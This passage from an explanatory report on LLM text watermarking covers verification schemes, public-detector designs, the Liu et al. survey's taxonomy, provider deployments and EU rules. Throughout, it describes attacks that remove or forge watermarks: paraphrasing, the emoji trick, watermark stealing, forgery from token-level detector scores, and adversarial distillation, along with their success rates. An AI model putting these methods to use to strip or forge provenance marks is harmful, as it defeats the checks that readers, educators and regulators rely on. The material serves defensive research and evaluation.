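Luan and colleagues keep the key with the provider but hide the text from it. In their scheme, VOW, the person checking a text scrambles each token and its context before sending them to the provider. The provider applies its key to them and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to earlier. The checker then unscrambles the results and counts the green tokens. The provider learns how many items the checker sent but not what they were. It can refuse to answer, but it cannot falsify the results without failing the proof.

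VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six in a million unwatermarked ones. But it reveals the colour of every token to the checker, which makes forgery easy. Luan and colleagues used only these colours and a separate language model to construct 1,000 texts, all of which passed as watermarked. The forged texts had a perplexity of 5.7, close to the 5.2 of genuine watermarked text. The scrambling that protects honest users also prevents the provider from recognising a forger's requests.

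### What a public detector gives an attacker

How much a detector helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. Milis, Sander and colleagues measured this in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) for four watermarks: one-key and two-key versions of KGW and of Gumbel-max, which uses a secret key to steer the random choice of each token. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the watermarked texts, and the detectors had a false positive rate of one in 1,000. The ranges below are the attackers' success rates across the four watermarks.

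| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4–95.2% | 81.4–98.9% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 1.5–34.4% | 1.6–40.4% | 15.9–98.7% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6.2–78.6% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56.3% |

A yes-or-no detector helped attackers very little with forging a watermark. It helped somewhat with removing one, mainly because attackers could see when to stop changing the text and so damaged it less. Simple rephrasing already removed most watermarks without a detector. Detectors that gave a score for each token made forgery a serious threat. Milis and colleagues add that a single score for the whole text reveals nearly as much, although an attacker needs many more queries to use it, and a provider can limit those queries.

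They cite UPV but did not test it, so applying these results to UPV is an inference. UPV's users can run the detector on their own computers, so nobody can limit their queries or hide its confidence score. In that respect it resembles the whole-text score more than the yes-or-no service. Its score may be harder to exploit because it comes from a neural network rather than a simple count, but the published experiments do not settle this.

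Milis and colleagues propose publishing only half of the watermark. Their design uses TextSeal, a Gumbel-max watermark from Meta, where several of them work. For each token, the software chooses at random between a public key and a private one. Anyone can test for the public half, while the provider tests both halves together and compares their scores. In genuine text the two scores should be similar. An attacker guided by the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one, so a large gap suggests tampering.

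The public half is a weaker detector on its own, missing 9.0% of unedited watermarked texts compared with 1.7% for both halves together. In one forgery test, attackers with token-level scores edited 20% of the words. Their forgeries passed the public detector 99.3% of the time, but only 18.8% of them also passed the provider's private tests. Attackers who adapted their edits to keep the gap small raised that share to 44.7%.

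The private tests offer less protection against removal. Rephrasing without a detector succeeded in about 82% of cases, and it weakens the public and private halves equally, so it leaves no gap between them. Attackers who rephrased with token-level scores and adapted to the private tests succeeded in 98.7% of cases. Milis and colleagues also tried making the public half more fragile so that ordinary rewriting would create a gap too, but this lost more detection than it gained.

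Their results support publishing a yes-or-no detector for half of the watermark, with limits on its use. A positive result would still be provisional, because only the provider could check for tampering. Anyone disputing it would have to rely on the provider's private test, so the design only partly removes the conflict of interest that Fairoze and colleagues describe.

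## What did the survey conclude, and how have its judgements held up?

Liu and colleagues posted their survey in December 2023, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in November 2024. They conclude that improving a text watermark in one respect tends to weaken it in another, so no method does well in all of them. That judgement has held up. The survey was a poorer guide to what companies would adopt. It called research on sampling-based watermarks "limited", but by late 2026 several large providers had chosen watermarks of this type.

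### How the survey sorts watermarks

The survey first separates methods that alter a finished text from methods that add the watermark while a model is writing. Anyone can use the first kind on any text, but the second requires control of the model.

| Where the mark goes | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text: format | Replace ordinary spaces with a Unicode character that looks the same | Resetting the spaces removes the mark |
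| Finished text: words | Give every word a secret 0 or 1, then swap words with a 0 for synonyms with a 1 | Random synonym changes can erase it |
| Finished text: grammar | Change "Ann wrote it" to "It was Ann who wrote it" to record a 1 | Each language needs its own rules |
| Finished text: full rewrite | Have a watermarked model paraphrase the text | It needs a capable second model |
| Model: training | Train a model on watermarked text until it produces the mark unaided | Further training can remove it |
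| Model: scoring | Raise the scores of green tokens, as KGW does | It shifts the model's word choices |
| Model: sampling | Use a secret key to settle the random choice of each token | Early versions always gave the same answer to the same prompt |

SIR and UPV both belong to the scoring group. Sampling methods leave the scores unchanged and replace the random numbers that the software uses to pick a token. In the version the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token.

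Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.6 and "large" has 0.4, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. The results are 0.31 for "big" and 0.41 for "large", so the software picks "large". Across many contexts, the software still picks "big" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. The detector recalculates r for every token in a text. The values average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

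Some sampling methods work on whole sentences. SemStamp divides the space of possible meanings into marked and unmarked regions, and the model rewrites each sentence until its meaning falls in a marked region.

### How researchers test them

The survey groups its tests under detectability, quality and robustness. Detectability includes the false positive rate and the length of text a detector needs, which the survey calls watermark size. One benchmark compared KGW with two sampling methods at a 2% false positive rate, and KGW needed the shortest texts.

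Most studies measure quality by perplexity, but practical tasks are more demanding. A single wrong token can break a program, so researchers run the code that a watermarked model writes and count how often it works. The survey also lists six methods that researchers tested on summarization by measuring word overlap with reference summaries. Only two of the six preserved quality, and both were designed to leave the model's average word probabilities unchanged.

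On robustness, the survey covers several attacks besides paraphrasing. In the emoji attack, a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes them all. The tokens before each word then differ from the ones that determined its green list, so the count of green tokens falls to chance. Another attack hides watermarked text inside human writing. When only 10% of a document is watermarked, this usually weakens detection more than most paraphrasing does. Attackers can also query a model, compare short fragments of its output with ordinary text and infer which words are green. This method, called watermark stealing, forged watermarks successfully more than 80% of the time.

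The survey's tables of successful methods rely on each study's own reported results. The studies used different models, texts and thresholds, so the tables are a better guide to what researchers have tried than to which method is best. MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit from Pan, Liu and others, makes direct comparison easier. It runs nine methods in one framework, including KGW, SIR, X-SIR and UPV, and applies the same tests of detectability, quality and robustness to all of them. It also shows how each method marks a text.

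### Why the goals compete

Liu and colleagues trace the competition to a shortage of acceptable texts. A prompt may have many possible answers, but the watermark has to work within the smaller set that are as good as the answer the model would have given without it.

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 acceptable answers, and an unwatermarked writer is equally likely to produce any of them. A detector with a 1% false positive rate can count only 100 of them as marked. If the watermark has to carry one of 16 messages, such as a code for the model version, each message gets about six answers. If each message must also survive light editing, the detector has to count the edited versions as marked too. If that takes 20 versions per message, the 100 answers can carry only five messages.

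A longer text eases the problem because it can be worded in many more ways. If two passages each have 10,000 acceptable versions, together they have 100 million, and a detector could count a million of those as marked. A watermark that carries more information, or withstands more editing, therefore usually needs a longer text.

The argument explains the direction of the trade-offs but not their size, since the survey does not estimate how many acceptable texts a real prompt has. The argument also does not show that existing methods use the available space well. The survey cites work that uses extra computing time, during either writing or detection, to gain robustness with less loss of quality.

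Identifying individual users makes the shortage worse. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, point out that false positives can rise with the number of keys a detector accepts. If a provider gave each of 1,000 customers a separate key, and each key had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 1% of human-written texts would match at least one customer's key.

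### Code and openly released models

Code leaves little room for a watermark because syntax often dictates the next token. The survey describes two partial remedies. One gives more weight in detection to the places where the model had a real choice, and the other adds no watermark where the model had little choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that future methods could also vary the formatting of code without changing what it does. But an attacker can do the same, and the survey reports that current watermarks hold up poorly against such changes.

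Anthropic, which now watermarks text from its Claude models, describes the same limit in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). It gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which only one continuation is right and the watermark has nothing to act on. For the same reason, code carries less of the mark than most prose, although its comments leave more freedom. Factual answers can also have this problem, as can texts in which Claude corrected only the punctuation.

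Openly released models are even harder to watermark. Because their users can switch off separate watermarking software, the developer has to train the mark into the model. The survey cites experiments in which even minimal further training removed the mark. OpenStamp, a later method that builds green lists into a model's final layer, makes the mark harder to switch off. But Phan and colleagues list fine-tuning and merging with another model as ways to weaken marks of this general kind.

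### Can a watermark expose a copied model?

According to the survey, watermarks can mitigate model extraction, the copying of a model by training on its answers. A watermark does not prevent the copying, so the claim depends on whether the copy inherits the watermark. The survey cites experiments in which models learned KGW and two sampling watermarks when given enough watermarked text and when the window was small.

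The owner can detect even a faint trace by combining many outputs. Suppose the copy uses green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. The z-score is only 0.28 for one 200-token answer, but 8.9 across 1,000 such answers, well above KGW's usual threshold of 4. Phan and colleagues note that this works only if the samples are sufficiently independent, so the owner has to allow for repeated prompts and duplicated text.

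A watermark that a rival's model learns easily is also easier to forge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A wide window makes forgery harder but weakens the watermark that the rival's model picks up. The rival may also try to avoid picking it up at all. In 2025, Pan, Liu, Hu and others studied whether a student model can learn from watermarked answers without learning the watermark. Phan and colleagues list adversarial distillation, training a copy in a way meant to defeat the watermark, among the threats to this kind of evidence. The survey's claim therefore holds best against a rival who doesn't try to avoid the watermark.

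### Can users tell that a model is watermarked?

A watermark that readers can't notice in a single answer may still be detectable by comparing many answers. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2025), with Hu as last author, tested this in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* Their method, Water-Probe, requires only the ability to send prompts, without a key or detector.

The method depends on the fact that most watermarks treat the same preceding tokens in the same way. It works in three steps:

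1. The tester writes two prompts that should produce very similar answers, and has the model begin each answer with an irrelevant prefix. Under a watermark, each prefix acts like a different key.
2. The tester repeats each prompt many times with each prefix and records how often the model chooses each possible answer.
3. The tester checks whether a given prefix shifts the choices in the same direction under both prompts. A watermark should produce matching shifts, while ordinary random variation should not.

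A second version of the method also covers watermarks that draw on a fixed list of keys instead of the preceding tokens. In tests on open models, it identified every type of watermark the researchers tried, using about 1,000 samples. Sampling watermarks can be identified too, even though they preserve the model's probabilities on average, because that average is taken over many keys. A service that uses only one key makes the same choices each time the same context occurs.

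The researchers found no watermark in the commercial models they tested. That result, presented in April 2025, suggests that those models had none of the kinds of watermark the method recognises, but it cannot rule out a scheme designed to evade the method. In the same work, they proposed such a scheme, called Waterbag, which made watermarked models hard to identify but did not weaken the detector.

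Some companies now announce their watermarks, which makes the test less necessary for their models. It could still be useful for others, such as xAI's Grok models. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, could not establish from public documents whether xAI watermarks their text.

### Which companies now watermark text

In 2024 OpenAI's main obstacle to watermarking was partly commercial. Willison (2024) reports that 69% of ChatGPT users in a company survey expected cheating detectors to cause false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Hamamoto recounts that OpenAI also said its method failed against translation, rewriting by another model and a version of the emoji trick, and that it feared a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

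The EU's AI Act reduced the commercial problem by requiring providers in the EU market to mark their output. According to GeekWire, about 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice, and 82 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

Milis and colleagues list text watermarks from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as deployed. All four belong to the family that preserves the model's word probabilities on average. Meta's is TextSeal, the two-key version of Aaronson's method. The other three differ in where they apply and who can check for them:

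| Provider | Watermark | Where it applies | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | The public SynthID checker covers images and video |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for developers elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations first |

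SynthID-Text picks tokens by tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, compares them using secret scores and keeps the winners of each round. The final token therefore tends to have a high score, which the detector looks for. Google tested the watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses. Hamamoto reports that the share of thumbs-up ratings changed by 0.01% and that responses took 0.57% longer.

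These results address Liu and colleagues' concern about overhead better than their concern about quality, since a thumbs-up is a coarse measure of quality. Their survey had questioned whether preserving the probabilities of one token at a time preserves a model's abilities over longer answers. Milis and colleagues explain one way it can fail to do so. If the same few words recur within an answer, the key produces the same random numbers and favours the same next word again.

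The survey also warned that these methods assume particular ways of picking tokens. Anthropic's current support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, gives a practical example in which six of the company's older models may not carry the watermark reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

OpenAI's results show how much the survey's other trade-offs still matter. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%. Hamamoto cites press reports of another test in which replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from about 92% to 66%.

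How far a positive result can be trusted depends on how much of the text being checked is watermarked. Phan and colleagues imagine a million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of those, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, correctly flags 900 documents and wrongly flags 999. At the rates OpenAI reported for 200-token passages, the same search would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 9,990. Such a detector might help a newsroom decide what to investigate, but a university could not fairly punish a student on that evidence alone.

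Even a correct detection doesn't show who had the ideas. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. So Anthropic says a watermark shows only that Claude may have processed the text.

### What the law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text, as well as to images, audio and video. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems released from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while those already on the market had until 2 December.

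Hamamoto notes that the Act allows techniques other than statistical watermarks, such as metadata and logging, but that the chosen solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the duty to mark also applies to companies that don't sign.

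A separate rule requires readers to be told that a text is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally applies to text published to inform the public on certain topics of public interest. The rule does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore print a carefully edited AI draft without a label, although the provider would still have had to mark the original output.

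Outside Europe, the rules for text are less clear. Milis and colleagues describe a general trend towards watermarking that includes California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with disclosure and detection tools, and Indian proposals for labelling AI-generated content and deepfakes. This does not establish that either place requires a watermark in plain text.

### The missing common detector

Liu and colleagues wanted a single platform that could check text for watermarks, and companies have moved closer to that for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for checking images and audio from OpenAI's systems, which carry Google's SynthID watermark. Google released its own checker for images and videos worldwide in October, and it will soon work with Apple's models, according to Romero's *Google's SynthID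 AI content detector expands globally* (2026).

Image files can carry signed metadata about their origin, but text has no equivalent, because a paragraph copied into an email loses any such record. Each provider holds its own key, so Anthropic can test for Claude's watermark but not for another company's, even where both use SynthID-Text. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and it is opening its detector to researchers first.

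A shared platform would also have to control the combined false positive rate. If it ran four companies' detectors, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, nearly 4% of human texts would trigger at least one of them. Lowering the combined rate to 1% would require a stricter threshold for each detector, and the detectors would then miss more short or edited watermarked texts.
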